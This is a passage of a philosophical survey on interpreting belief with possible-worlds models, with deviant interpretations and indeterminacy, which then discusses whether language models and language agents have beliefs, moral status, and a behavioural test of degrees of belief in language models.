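Marti's data are the sentences that the subject accepts, meaning those she is disposed to assert sincerely or to answer "yes" to. He doesn't model her reasons for speaking, so the interpreter must already know that she is sincere. To use the logical structure of her sentences, the interpreter also needs a hypothesis about which of her expressions mean "and", "or" and "not". Quine proposed tests for such hypotheses. For instance, someone who accepts a conjunction should accept both halves. But Marti says he has no idea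 how an account could find these expressions in the first place.

Even complete knowledge of what a subject's sentences mean needn't settle what she believes. In the three-world model of rain (w), drops without rain (v) and a dry window (u), suppose we know that p means that it is raining and q that there are drops on the window, and we know only that the subject accepts q and doesn't accept p. Her belief set may be {w, v}, in which case she is undecided about rain, or {v}, in which case she believes that it isn't raining. A radical interpreter also doesn't know what the sentences mean, unless their meanings depend on facts outside the subject. In that case, the subject's ignorance of those facts can leave her with an empty belief set, as it did the stargazer.

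Fixing the beliefs first leaves the meanings too open, as with the subject standing in the rain, whose sentence had four candidate meanings. It can also restrict them too much, which is why Marti split the world where the man is 1.8 metres tall. In general, a splitting is a larger domain W′ with a function f from W′ onto W. Each world w′ in W′ has the same basic facts as f(w′), and the belief set becomes f⁻¹[B], the set of all copies of worlds in B, so the subject's beliefs about the basic facts stay the same.

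Splitting can also hide a mistake in the domain. Suppose our worlds differ only in the man's height, and the subject uses p to say that it is raining. She knows how tall he is but not whether it is raining, so she accepts neither p nor its negation. If we split the world where he is 1.8 metres tall, we get a model that fits her perfectly, but in which p is a vague sentence about height. We should have added worlds that differ in the weather instead. Marti thinks telling these two cases apart is an important problem and says he doesn't know a good solution.

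The openness of meanings is easier to reduce, because we can observe the subject in several situations. Let S be the set of situations, b(s) her belief set in situation s, and a(s) the set of sentences she accepts there. We suppose that we know both a and b, and look for one interpretation function I that works throughout, so that she accepts p in s exactly when b(s) ⊆ I(p). For sentences whose internal structure we ignore, Marti proves that such a function exists if and only if the following holds for every situation s and every set of situations T:

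if b(s) ⊆ ⋃{b(t) : t ∈ T}, then ⋂{a(t) : t ∈ T} ⊆ a(s)

If every world she leaves open in s is also open to her in some situation in T, then she must accept in s any sentence she accepts in all the situations in T. For example, she stands by the window after the rain and sees drops on it, so her belief set is {v}. Later she sees that the glass is dry, so her belief set is {u}. On another day she is on a beach far away and doesn't know whether the window is wet or dry, so her belief set is {v, u}. If she accepts a sentence on both occasions at the window, she must also accept it on the beach.

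The condition is necessary because, if she accepts p in every situation in T, then I(p) contains all the belief sets b(t), so it contains their union and therefore b(s). The condition is also sufficient. When it holds, we can let I(p) be the union of her belief sets in all the situations where she accepts p, and she then accepts p wherever the model requires it and nowhere else.

The theorem guarantees that an interpretation fitting the agent's behaviour exists, but not that it is unique. The proof gives each sentence the smallest meaning that fits, and larger ones may fit too. Marti's subject accepted p in the rain but not on the beach, which satisfied the theorem's condition but left three possible meanings for p. The meaning would be unique if, for each world in the domain, we had observed her in a situation where her belief set contained only that world, because p would then be true at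 exactly the worlds where she accepted it. Even then, it would be unique only relative to the domain and belief sets we supplied.

If we also know which of her expressions mean "and", "or" and "not", Marti's result for split worlds adds a condition. Whenever her belief sets in several situations share a world, the sentences she accepts in those situations must be jointly consistent, because they are all true at that world.

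### Assuming only what she can see

Marti acknowledges that it is a lot to ask of a radical interpreter to know all of someone's beliefs in every situation. He therefore replaces the belief set b(s) with an evidence set e(s), which contains the worlds compatible with what the subject perceives. We can often tell what she perceives by watching what happens to her, for example when she gets wet.

We then need to know how she goes beyond her evidence. A simple proposal gives her a fixed set U of worlds compatible with her prior beliefs, so that b(s) = U ∩ e(s). Marti shows that this fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a woman sees drops on the window and concludes that it is raining. She must have ruled out v, the world with drops and no rain. She goes up to the glass and sees that the rain has just stopped, so her evidence set is now {v}. Her belief set is therefore empty, and the model implies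 that she accepts everything, when she has only changed her mind.

Marti therefore gives the agent an ordering of worlds by plausibility, and lets b(s) be the set of the most plausible worlds in e(s). She ranks w above v, so she believes that it is raining until she sees that it isn't. For sentences without internal structure, behaviour fits such a model exactly when it satisfies a weaker version of the earlier condition, with e in place of b and "=" in place of the first "⊆". Marti thinks this is probably the most balanced of his accounts, and that sufficiently rich behaviour fixes the plausibility ordering reasonably well.

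An agent's behaviour can only be so rich. Ines has seen salt dissolve in water many times, and accepts "Salt dissolves everywhere". Some large region contains everything that she and her ancestors have ever perceived or affected. On a deviant interpretation, her word "dissolves" applies to things that dissolve inside the region and to things outside it that do not dissolve.

| | Ordinary interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
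|---|---|---|
| What she finds more plausible | salt behaves the same way outside as inside | salt behaves the opposite way outside |
| What "Salt dissolves everywhere" means | it dissolves inside and outside | it dissolves inside but not outside |
| What she believes after seeing salt dissolve | it dissolves inside and outside | it dissolves inside but not outside |
| Does she accept the sentence? | yes | yes |
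| What she would believe if salt stopped dissolving here | it dissolves nowhere | it dissolves only outside |
| Would she still accept the sentence? | no | no |

The same construction works whenever the subject's perception never separates certain worlds. Let π be a rearrangement of the worlds that maps every evidence set e(s) onto itself. If we apply π to her plausibility ordering and to the meanings of all her sentences, her belief set changes from b(s) to π[b(s)] and the meaning of φ changes from I(φ) to π[I(φ)]. Because b(s) ⊆ I(φ) exactly when π[b(s)] ⊆ π[I(φ)], she accepts the same sentences as before. In Ines's case, watching her actions as well wouldn't help us choose between the interpretations, since nothing she can do makes a difference outside the region.

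Other deviant interpretations change what words refer to without changing the worlds at which whole sentences are true. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, discusses arguments that there is no fact of the matter about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Suppose "London" refers to Sydney and "Sydney" to London, and "is large" applies to Sydney when London is large and to London when Sydney is. "London is large" is then true at exactly the same worlds as before. If beliefs are sets of worlds, this swap leaves every belief unchanged, and Marti can set it aside because he doesn't analyse sentences into names and predicates. The swap matters to anyone who thinks that a belief about London is different from a belief about Sydney even when the two are true at the same worlds. Ines's case is worse, because its two interpretations ascribe different sets of worlds.

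### Ways to exclude the deviant interpretation

Charity seems to exclude the deviant interpretation because we think salt dissolves outside the region, and that interpretation makes Ines wrong about this. But suppose that, unknown to everyone, salt doesn't dissolve there. An interpreter who somehow knew this and wanted to make as many of her beliefs true as possible would have a reason to prefer the deviant interpretation, and would credit her with a true belief she had no means of acquiring. What she believes about distant salt shouldn't depend on how distant salt behaves. Charity doesn't help at all with London and Sydney, since every sentence keeps its truth value.

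Lewis (1983, 1984) proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others and so more eligible to be meant. On his view, when two interpretations fit equally well, the one that assigns more natural meanings is correct. Dissolving is more natural than dissolving inside a region or failing to dissolve outside it, so Ines means dissolving. Likewise, being large is more natural than the property that Sydney has when London is large. The proposal gives the right answer in both cases, provided that the world contains such a ranking. But naturalness can't always take priority, because people have words for unnatural groups of things. A gardener uses "weed" for plants that have little in common except that nobody wants them there, and she doesn't mean any botanical kind that roughly matches that group. The interpreter therefore has to weigh naturalness against fit with the speaker's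 use. It is also unclear why a property's naturalness should bear on what somebody thinks.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams holds that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes her most rational, given her evidence and her dispositions to act. He requires substantive rationality, which includes drawing the conclusions that the evidence supports. Coherence alone wouldn't be enough, since Ines is equally coherent on both interpretations. On the ordinary interpretation, she sees salt dissolve and concludes that it dissolves elsewhere too, while on the deviant one she concludes that elsewhere it doesn't, which is a bad inference. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams uses the same idea against interpretations that assign our concepts strange referents. The properties they assign are unfit for genuine explanations, so they make the agent worse at explaining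 what she observes. On this view, natural meanings are preferable because good reasoning uses them.

Imogen Dickie objects that this ties what people think about to how helpful their surroundings are. She imagines Sally, who watches coloured balls and notices a pattern suggesting that red balls turn upwards, but a demon is hitting the balls on a whim. Colour doesn't explain how they move, so redness is as useless as any twisted property, and by Williams's standard nothing seems to favour the ordinary interpretation. Yet Sally can follow a particular ball with her eyes and think about it.

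Williams replies that "all red balls turn upwards" is false but still a good explanation of Sally's data, and that she is justified in believing it. This requires a property to be equally fit for explanation at every world, including the demon's. He defends this with Alvin Plantinga's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that reliably reaches the truth in normal circumstances, and he argues that the demon's world is not normal. The reply is consistent, but it makes what Sally means by "red" depend on a disputed question in epistemology. Williams admits that if fitness for explanation varied with what explains things at each world, Dickie would appear to be right.

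Others would look inside the agent. David Chalmers suggests that perception might already supply enough content to exclude deviant readings of spatial concepts, with thought inheriting that content through inference. On Williams's own account, a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by, but he doubts that such functions can exclude the deviant readings. Ines's perceptual states, and those of the ancestors from whom she inherited them, have only ever responded to things inside the region. There, dissolving and its deviant counterpart always occur together, so a state with the function of responding to one seems to have the function of responding to the other. Williams says only that there is a fair chance of this result, and he leaves open that a better causal theory, or one based on conscious experience, could avoid it.

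Williams is more confident about swapped objects. Suppose London bears relation R to Sydney exactly when a certain cup is on a certain saucer. Anything caused by the cup's being on the saucer is then caused by a condition necessarily equivalent to London's bearing R to Sydney. To say that only the cup is involved, we need a notion of cause or function that distinguishes between necessarily equivalent conditions. Many people will think that causation does distinguish between them, but Williams didn't want to assume this in an account of where representation comes from.

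Williams also gives internal facts another role. Adam Pautz argues that the correct interpretation depends only on surface facts, such as a creature's conscious experiences, its actions and the sentences it accepts. Williams imagines a creature that matches Sally in all these respects but produces its responses from an enormous lookup table, and he denies that it shares her rich beliefs. On his revised view, a creature's internal structure determines what kind of interpretation we should consider (language-like or map-like, for example), and rationality then selects among interpretations of that kind. This distinguishes Sally from the lookup-table creature, but it doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations of Ines, because her internal structure is the same on both.

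We could also accept the indeterminacy. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison suits London and Sydney, where the rivals agree about when each sentence is true, but not Ines, who is right about distant salt on one interpretation and wrong on the other. Someone who accepts both as equally correct could say that she believes only what they agree on, that salt dissolves inside the region. But we can construct a similar rival for almost any belief about things too far away to affect anyone, and people do seem to have such beliefs. Marti tolerates some indeterminacy as long as interpretation still constrains what the subject believes and means. By that standard, Ines's belief about the salt in her kitchen is secure, but her belief about salt beyond the region depends on whether we may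 count good inference among the facts that fix what she thinks.

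## Views on whether artificial systems have beliefs

In 1978 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote to the linguist Barbara Partee about her paper "Semantics – Mathematics or Psychology?" The question in her title came out of attempts to combine two traditions, which *Changing notions of linguistic competence in the history of formal semantics* calls Fregean and Chomskyan. Fregeans, including Montague, study meanings as abstract objects, without considering speakers' psychology. Chomskyans regard a language as something its speakers know, so they expect a theory of meaning to describe part of a speaker's mind. The two traditions conflict over belief reports, because sets of possible worlds can't represent a person's failure to recognise that two sentences are equivalent.

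McCarthy replied that machines have this limitation too. No program can determine, for every pair of sentences in predicate logic, whether they are equivalent. If a machine knows only what it can say, it will sometimes know something in one wording but not in an equivalent one. Any machine that people could build would have much tighter limits. A theorist therefore can't defend closure by modelling computers instead of people.

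Montague identified a proposition with a function from worlds to truth values. McCarthy preferred to treat propositions as objects in their own right, with a separate relation, holds(p, w), for the worlds at which each one is true. Montague's view then needs an extra axiom:

if holds(p, w) ↔ holds(q, w) for every world w, then p = q

Without the axiom, a modeller can say that a machine believes p but not q, even when p and q are true at the same worlds. McCarthy expected many such systems to be useful, with different rules for substituting one expression for another. He also thought that different ways of ascribing belief would suit different circumstances, and that people could be brought up to switch between them in conversation.

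Partee was more interested than McCarthy in the believer's own model. In *Montague Grammar and Issues of Psychological Reality* (1980), she observed that a speaker who fitted Montague's theory would have to be able to conceive of a complete description of every possible world, as God might. Real people have partial descriptions, such as "like the actual world except that Shirley is a linguist", which leaves open what Shirley has read and whom she has met. They build these descriptions from experience, so their ideas of what is possible probably differ, and Partee suggested that psychologists could study the differences. On her approach, the domain of possible worlds is partly a fact about the believer that we can investigate, whereas McCarthy left more of the choice of domain to whoever ascribes the beliefs.

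### McCarthy's criteria

McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. In his simplest example, he ascribes to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. We choose the language in which we state its beliefs, and the thermostat doesn't need the concept of "too cold".

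McCarthy doubted that anyone could define, for all machines at once, what a machine believes in a given state. He instead gave criteria for judging a proposed definition for a particular machine in its surroundings. The beliefs it ascribes should include obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change in plausible ways as information comes in. They should explain the machine's behavior as a way of achieving its goals. The machine should believe what it asserts, unless we have given it a goal that involves lying. We should also prefer to ascribe fewer beliefs, which is why we ascribe none to a stone.

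More than one B may do well by these criteria. McCarthy's rule is then:

the machine believes p in state s if and only if B(s, p) for every reasonably good B

We could also say that the thermostat believes it is 17 degrees and believes it should be 20. It follows that the room is too cold, so this ascription agrees with the simpler one on that belief, and by McCarthy's rule the thermostat has it. Whether the thermostat also believes it is 17 degrees depends on whether the simpler ascription is good enough. McCarthy wasn't sure which ascription was better, but he would choose the more detailed one if he wanted to allow for errors in the thermometer, so some of the thermostat's beliefs depend on the purpose of the ascription.

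McCarthy didn't expect radically different ascriptions to do equally well for systems of practical interest. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where we can't prove that our solution is the only one, but people almost never find a second unless the message is very short. He added that if there were rival ascriptions, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances. But we wouldn't notice such an ambiguity in Ines, because both interpretations of her predict the same behaviour. McCarthy could exclude the deviant interpretation by his requirement that beliefs change in plausible ways, as Williams excludes it by appealing to good inference, but the comparison with cryptograms gives no independent reason to exclude it.

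### Agents that plan a party

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories of belief and desire they consider. A language agent combines a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue a text, with files that record observations, plans and goals. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each agent has a backstory and a "memory stream" of everything it observes. The language model selects relevant memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

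Stalnaker explains belief as a disposition to act, so his account is a form of dispositionalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such accounts narrow if they leave out dispositions to have conscious experiences. They suggest that an agent in Smallville believes P when its memory stream contains a sentence with the content P, because the sentence affects what the agent plans, says and does. Interpretationists can agree that the agent has beliefs and desires, since its conversations have little in common apart from a party.

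Pure interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, while supplemented interpretationists add background conditions. The pure view may imply that thermometers have beliefs. McCarthy was willing to say that thermostats do, but Dennett requires that ascribing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat would probably fail this test, since McCarthy himself says we can understand one without mentioning beliefs, but the party planner is much more likely to pass.

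This is a good argument that the agent believes something, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume the content of the belief when they read the sentences in the memory stream as ordinary English. Suppose that whenever the memory stream mentioned the café, the agent went to the building the other residents call the library. The memory stream, read as English, would then be evidence for one belief and the agent's behaviour evidence for another. A narrow dispositionalist should go by the behaviour, and if that fits several contents equally well, the agent has a belief with indeterminate content.

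Eric Schwitzgebel's view leads to a different kind of indeterminacy. He counts dispositions to conscious experience as part of belief, so on his view an agent that acts and reasons like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case. There is no definite answer to whether such an agent believes anything, whereas Ines clearly believed something about salt and the question was what she believed.

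### Reproduced text and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that transmits what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a position they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their text derives from the meaning of human text.

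Lederman and Mahowald answer the objection that models write new sentences by describing a simple program that replaces every name in a sentence with a random name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it may print "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever thought of that sentence, but it is meaningful because the name comes from meaningful text and the program preserves the structure of the original. Similarly, language models produce text that people can understand because developers train them on such text, and they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. On this view, we know what a model's words mean without finding out what it believes, whereas with the stranger who says "Pui pui" we had to find out both the meaning and the belief.

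The argument fails for names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if the model followed the instructions, no one in the training data had used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something by it. If the model has intentions, that theory explains how "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

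A defender of bibliotechnism could try to find the intention in a person instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people whose feedback developers use in training. But models without this training also produce meaningful text, and could probably invent names too.
- The model's creators. But two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names.
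- The user. But a program that generates random prompts might produce the same request by chance.
- The reader. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that we should assign the meanings that would give an interpreter the most knowledge. But if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, its croak would then seem to count as a word.

They think the reader is the most promising of these, and they have some sympathy with denying that the new names refer at all. They conclude only that new names are some evidence of beliefs and intentions. The Robespierre example may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the model writes its answer piece by piece and could have produced the name first, then added facts that happened to fit Robespierre. If we restarted it from the name and it described Danton, an earlier intention to refer to Robespierre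 would be a poor explanation. They find it more powerful when a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. The picture is there to be named, whatever the model may have intended beforehand.

Lederman and Mahowald also give an interpretationist argument that doesn't depend on names. On their account, an explanation is good if it makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We can predict this more easily by supposing that the model believes what the user said than by calculating with its internal numbers. If the model gave radically inconsistent answers about Lu, we would lose the reason to ascribe beliefs about him to it. If its answers were that inconsistent about everything, interpretationists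 would conclude that it had no beliefs.

### Ascribing beliefs by default

Cappelen and Dever now defend a much stronger view, the Whole Hog Thesis. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", and reports their argument that we make sense of chatbots by ascribing many attitudes and abilities together. If we say that a chatbot answered a question about trains, for example, we would normally also say that it understood the question and believed its answer, and it is hard to keep the first description while withdrawing the other two. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT means what it says, so they treat the ordinary meanings of its words as given. If those meanings turned out not to fit, they would probably revise the theory of meaning before giving up the claim that ChatGPT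 has beliefs, since they already proposed revisions to the theory in 2021.

Cappelen and Dever also point out that the early chatbot ELIZA soon stops seeming like a speaker, while current models go on seeming like one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that models can become less accurate in long conversations. They add that a model that stayed consistent might only be better at creating the impression that misled ELIZA's users. The second objection is more serious for Cappelen and Dever, because better performance won't answer it. It is less serious for interpretationists, who hold that if attributing beliefs to a system explains its behaviour well enough, there is nothing more to its having them.

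Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take a more modest position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They hold that we should ascribe beliefs to a system that converses as if it had them, unless we find a reason not to. They argue that if a long correspondence convinced us that a pen-pal had a coherent view of the world, we would think he had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to stop thinking so just because he turned out to be a machine. They limit this default to mental states that require few metaphysical assumptions, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and recommend more caution about consciousness.

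A common reason to withdraw an ascription is that a language model passes some tests of an ability and fails others. A pupil who does well only on his own tutor's arithmetic tests may have memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but argue that a model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. Language models became known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception. This limit can also be a reason to change the domain of possible worlds. If the worlds differ in how many times each letter occurs in a word, we will describe the language model as having a false belief about spelling, when its answer may not reflect any belief about letters.

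The default is to take our ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs as given, including the standpoint from which we ascribe them. If later evidence counts against an ascription, we become less confident that the system has the belief. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but when two ascriptions fit everything the system does, as they do for Ines, ordinarily we pick one without showing that the other is wrong.

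### Contact with the world, and consciousness

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models can't understand language, partly because they have no perceptual contact with the things people talk about. On this argument, a model that prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564" has no way to identify Shakespeare, and so presumably has no belief about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it, that we can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him, so a model may be able to refer to him if it belongs to our community too. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply instead that meanings depend on how concepts relate to one another, which a model can learn from text. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply could establish what a model's "Shakespeare" refers to, but,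 as with the stargazer's "Phosphorus", that wouldn't settle what the model believes.

Other sceptics think that a belief must be the kind of state that living things have. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationists can tell a coherent and useful story that is false, as when we say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the floor. Chalmers proposes instead to ascribe "quasi-beliefs", which explain behaviour as beliefs do but may not be genuine beliefs. DeVita finds these explanations hollow and proposes diagrams with no psychological terms. In the diagram closest to belief, a query leads through a base of information to an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This diagram avoids the word "belief", but we can't use it to learn what information the system has unless someone can say what the items in the base and the output mean.

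Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against making belief depend on consciousness. If advanced aliens contacted us, they say, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive against the view that we must settle whether something is conscious before we can know whether it has beliefs. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that the aliens were at least borderline believers.

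### Which thing is the believer

When we discuss language models, we have to ask what the believer is, which we rarely have to do with people. Lederman and Mahowald ascribe beliefs to the language model, Grzankowski and colleagues mainly to dialogue agents such as ChatGPT, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to a language model together with a set of files.

A trained network can run many conversations at once. Suppose one user tells it that Lu is a historian, another tells it that Lu is a plumber, and it answers each of them accordingly. If h is a world where Lu is a historian and p is one where he is a plumber, we get these results:

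| Believer | What counts as its belief | Belief set | Opinion about Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | whatever it asserts in any conversation | ∅ | believes everything |
| The network | only what it asserts in every conversation | {h, p} | undecided |
| The first conversation | whatever the network asserts in it | {h} | he is a historian |
| The second conversation | whatever the network asserts in it | {p} | he is a plumber |

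The second row suits general beliefs, such as that historians read a lot, which the network is likely to express to both users. The last two rows are better for predicting its next answer about Lu. We could combine the rows by giving the network a separate belief set for each conversation, as Stalnaker gives one person several. But a person can often combine her belief sets when someone asks the right question, whereas these two conversations stay separate unless a program passes text between them, which is a reason to count them as two believers. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to a computer's basic hardware without its program, and it is similarly hard to ascribe them to a network that isn't processing any text.

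A persona is a character that the network writes as. Suppose the first user asks the network to write as Marie, who has mistaken Lu for a plumber. The conversation then contains the user's statement that Lu is a historian and Marie's assertion that he is a plumber. Marie believes that he is a plumber, at least in the sense that characters in novels believe things. If the conversation is the believer, Marie's assertion must be pretense, and we would have to extend McCarthy's exception for lying to role play.

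We can find out what an actor thinks by talking to her after the play, but a network gives all its answers in some conversation, and its usual manner as a helpful assistant may be one more persona. Someone could reply that the assistant is special because it has the same opinions in most conversations, which we can test. The agents in Smallville are more independent than Marie. The same language model runs them all, but each has its own memories and plans, which last from day to day.

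McCarthy's heating system suggests a way to choose what to ascribe beliefs to. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve rather than either mistake, but he had ascribed beliefs to the parts he suspected. Similarly, developers thinking of retraining a network might ascribe beliefs to the network, while a user who wants to predict the next reply might ascribe them to the conversation. This is acceptable if we ascribe beliefs in order to predict and repair things, but harder to accept if we owe something to whatever has the beliefs, because the number of believers in Smallville shouldn't depend on what we want to predict.

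### Moral status

Many who argue that artificial systems have beliefs do not claim that the systems are conscious. Lederman and Mahowald are sceptical that language models are conscious, and note that many philosophers ascribe beliefs to spiders and fish. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever's defence is neutral about consciousness. Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. They point out that a system can have agency without having welfare or a claim to moral consideration.

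Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect belief and desire with moral status, and they argue that the connection doesn't require consciousness. On one leading theory of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that the subject's desires are satisfied. If a language agent planning a party wants the party to succeed, a successful party is good for it. Anything with wellbeing has a moral status that obliges us to consider what is good or bad for it. They don't claim to have proved that language agents have wellbeing, but they think the uncertainty is enough to require us to reassess how we treat these agents. Some philosophers hold that desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. If that is right and language agents can't feel pleasure, they have no desires and the argument fails.

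Even if the argument succeeds, we need to interpret the agent to know what would be good for it. If its desires are indeterminate between two kinds of party, part of its wellbeing is indeterminate too. We also need to know which thing has the desires. If each set of files in Smallville belongs to a separate subject, deleting the party planner's files the day before the party would frustrate one of that subject's desires, but if the subject is the language model, the deletion would not change it.

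## Behavioural tests of belief in language models

Interpretationists treat whether a language model has beliefs as partly an experimental question, and they count inconsistent answers as evidence that it doesn't. But people are inconsistent too. Someone may call an event 60% likely and then refuse a favourable bet on it, and we don't conclude that she has no beliefs. An experimenter therefore needs a way to measure how consistent a model's answers are.

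In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) propose a behavioural test of belief. They ask a model many questions that bear on the same uncertain matter, infer a degree of belief from some of the answers, and check how well the inferred belief predicts the rest.

### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder use 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a United States health survey, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the question is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social-science experiment and forecasts whether the average response was higher in condition A than in condition B.

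Each case comes with sixteen questions. Three ask how likely the answer is to be yes, and the model replies with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the standard to the model. The other twelve specify it, in three forms that are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. For a standard of 20%, they are:

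| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

A model that gives the patient a 30% chance of disease should accept this bet, because the expected gain is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. It should decline a bet that gains only 2 points, because the expected gain is then 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points.

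For each case, Smolin and Wilder infer a number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. If any relation between z and the answers were allowed, one number could encode any behaviour at all. Its first decimal digit could record the answer to the first question, its second digit the answer to the second, and so on. They therefore require each decision to follow a simple rule:

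logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model decides "yes" on question j, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely. The probabilities the model reports must average z. The sixteen answers must also be statistically independent given z, so z must account for everything they have in common.

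### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the rules on one set of cases, then used them on new cases to predict all thirteen decisions from the three reports of likelihood, and the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers.

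Less capable models scored much lower. They were more likely to decide "yes" when z was higher, but the relation was weak and noisy, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a single value of z. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two numbers instead of one and allowing more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions. The comparison between models is slightly uneven because Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which a model gave an unreadable answer, which removed more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

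A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in fitting the rules. For this, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate αⱼ and βⱼ with a shared pair and put the instructed threshold τⱼ into the rule:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

They could then fit the rule on thresholds and costs and use it to predict bets, or fit it on two domains and apply it to the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the form of the question and the domain were new, explaining roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

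The strongest models also reported their degrees of belief well. Their answer to the one question that asked for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined. Weaker models were sensitive to wording and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that we can still usefully ascribe degrees of belief to these models, though the models may not hold them as probabilities.

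For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about such cases. The beliefs needn't be true, since a model that was consistently wrong about kidneys could score just as well. Every prompt also includes an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model can write down a probability and compare it with the standard, and the score may partly reflect skill at working through decision problems. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

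### The question the experimenters choose

In possible-worlds terms, every case has a domain of two worlds, one where the answer to the experimenters' question is yes and one where it is no. The weight of the yes world is z. The experiment measures how a model splits its confidence between these worlds, but doesn't test whether the model would divide the possibilities into these two worlds if nobody had asked the question.

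Suppose a model doesn't distinguish chronic kidney disease from kidney disease in general. It might still rank the patients consistently, but z would measure its confidence that a patient has some kidney disease. All sixteen questions concern chronic kidney disease, so the confusion would affect them all alike and the predictions would be just as good. Adding a second number wouldn't reveal the confusion either, because that helps only if the sixteen answers depend on two quantities in different proportions. To detect it, we would need to ask about patients with other kidney diseases, just as we needed to show the stargazer Mars. The questions also raise the possibility of disease, so they can't show whether the model would have thought of it unprompted.

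The experimenters supply part of the interpretation in two other ways. They state the pay-offs, so they don't have to infer what the model wants, although a model that refuses a bet its reported probability favours may be averse to risk, as Smolin and Wilder note. The experimenters also fix the scale of z by taking the model's reported probabilities at face value. Without this assumption, they could stretch or shift the scale and adjust αⱼ and βⱼ to compensate.

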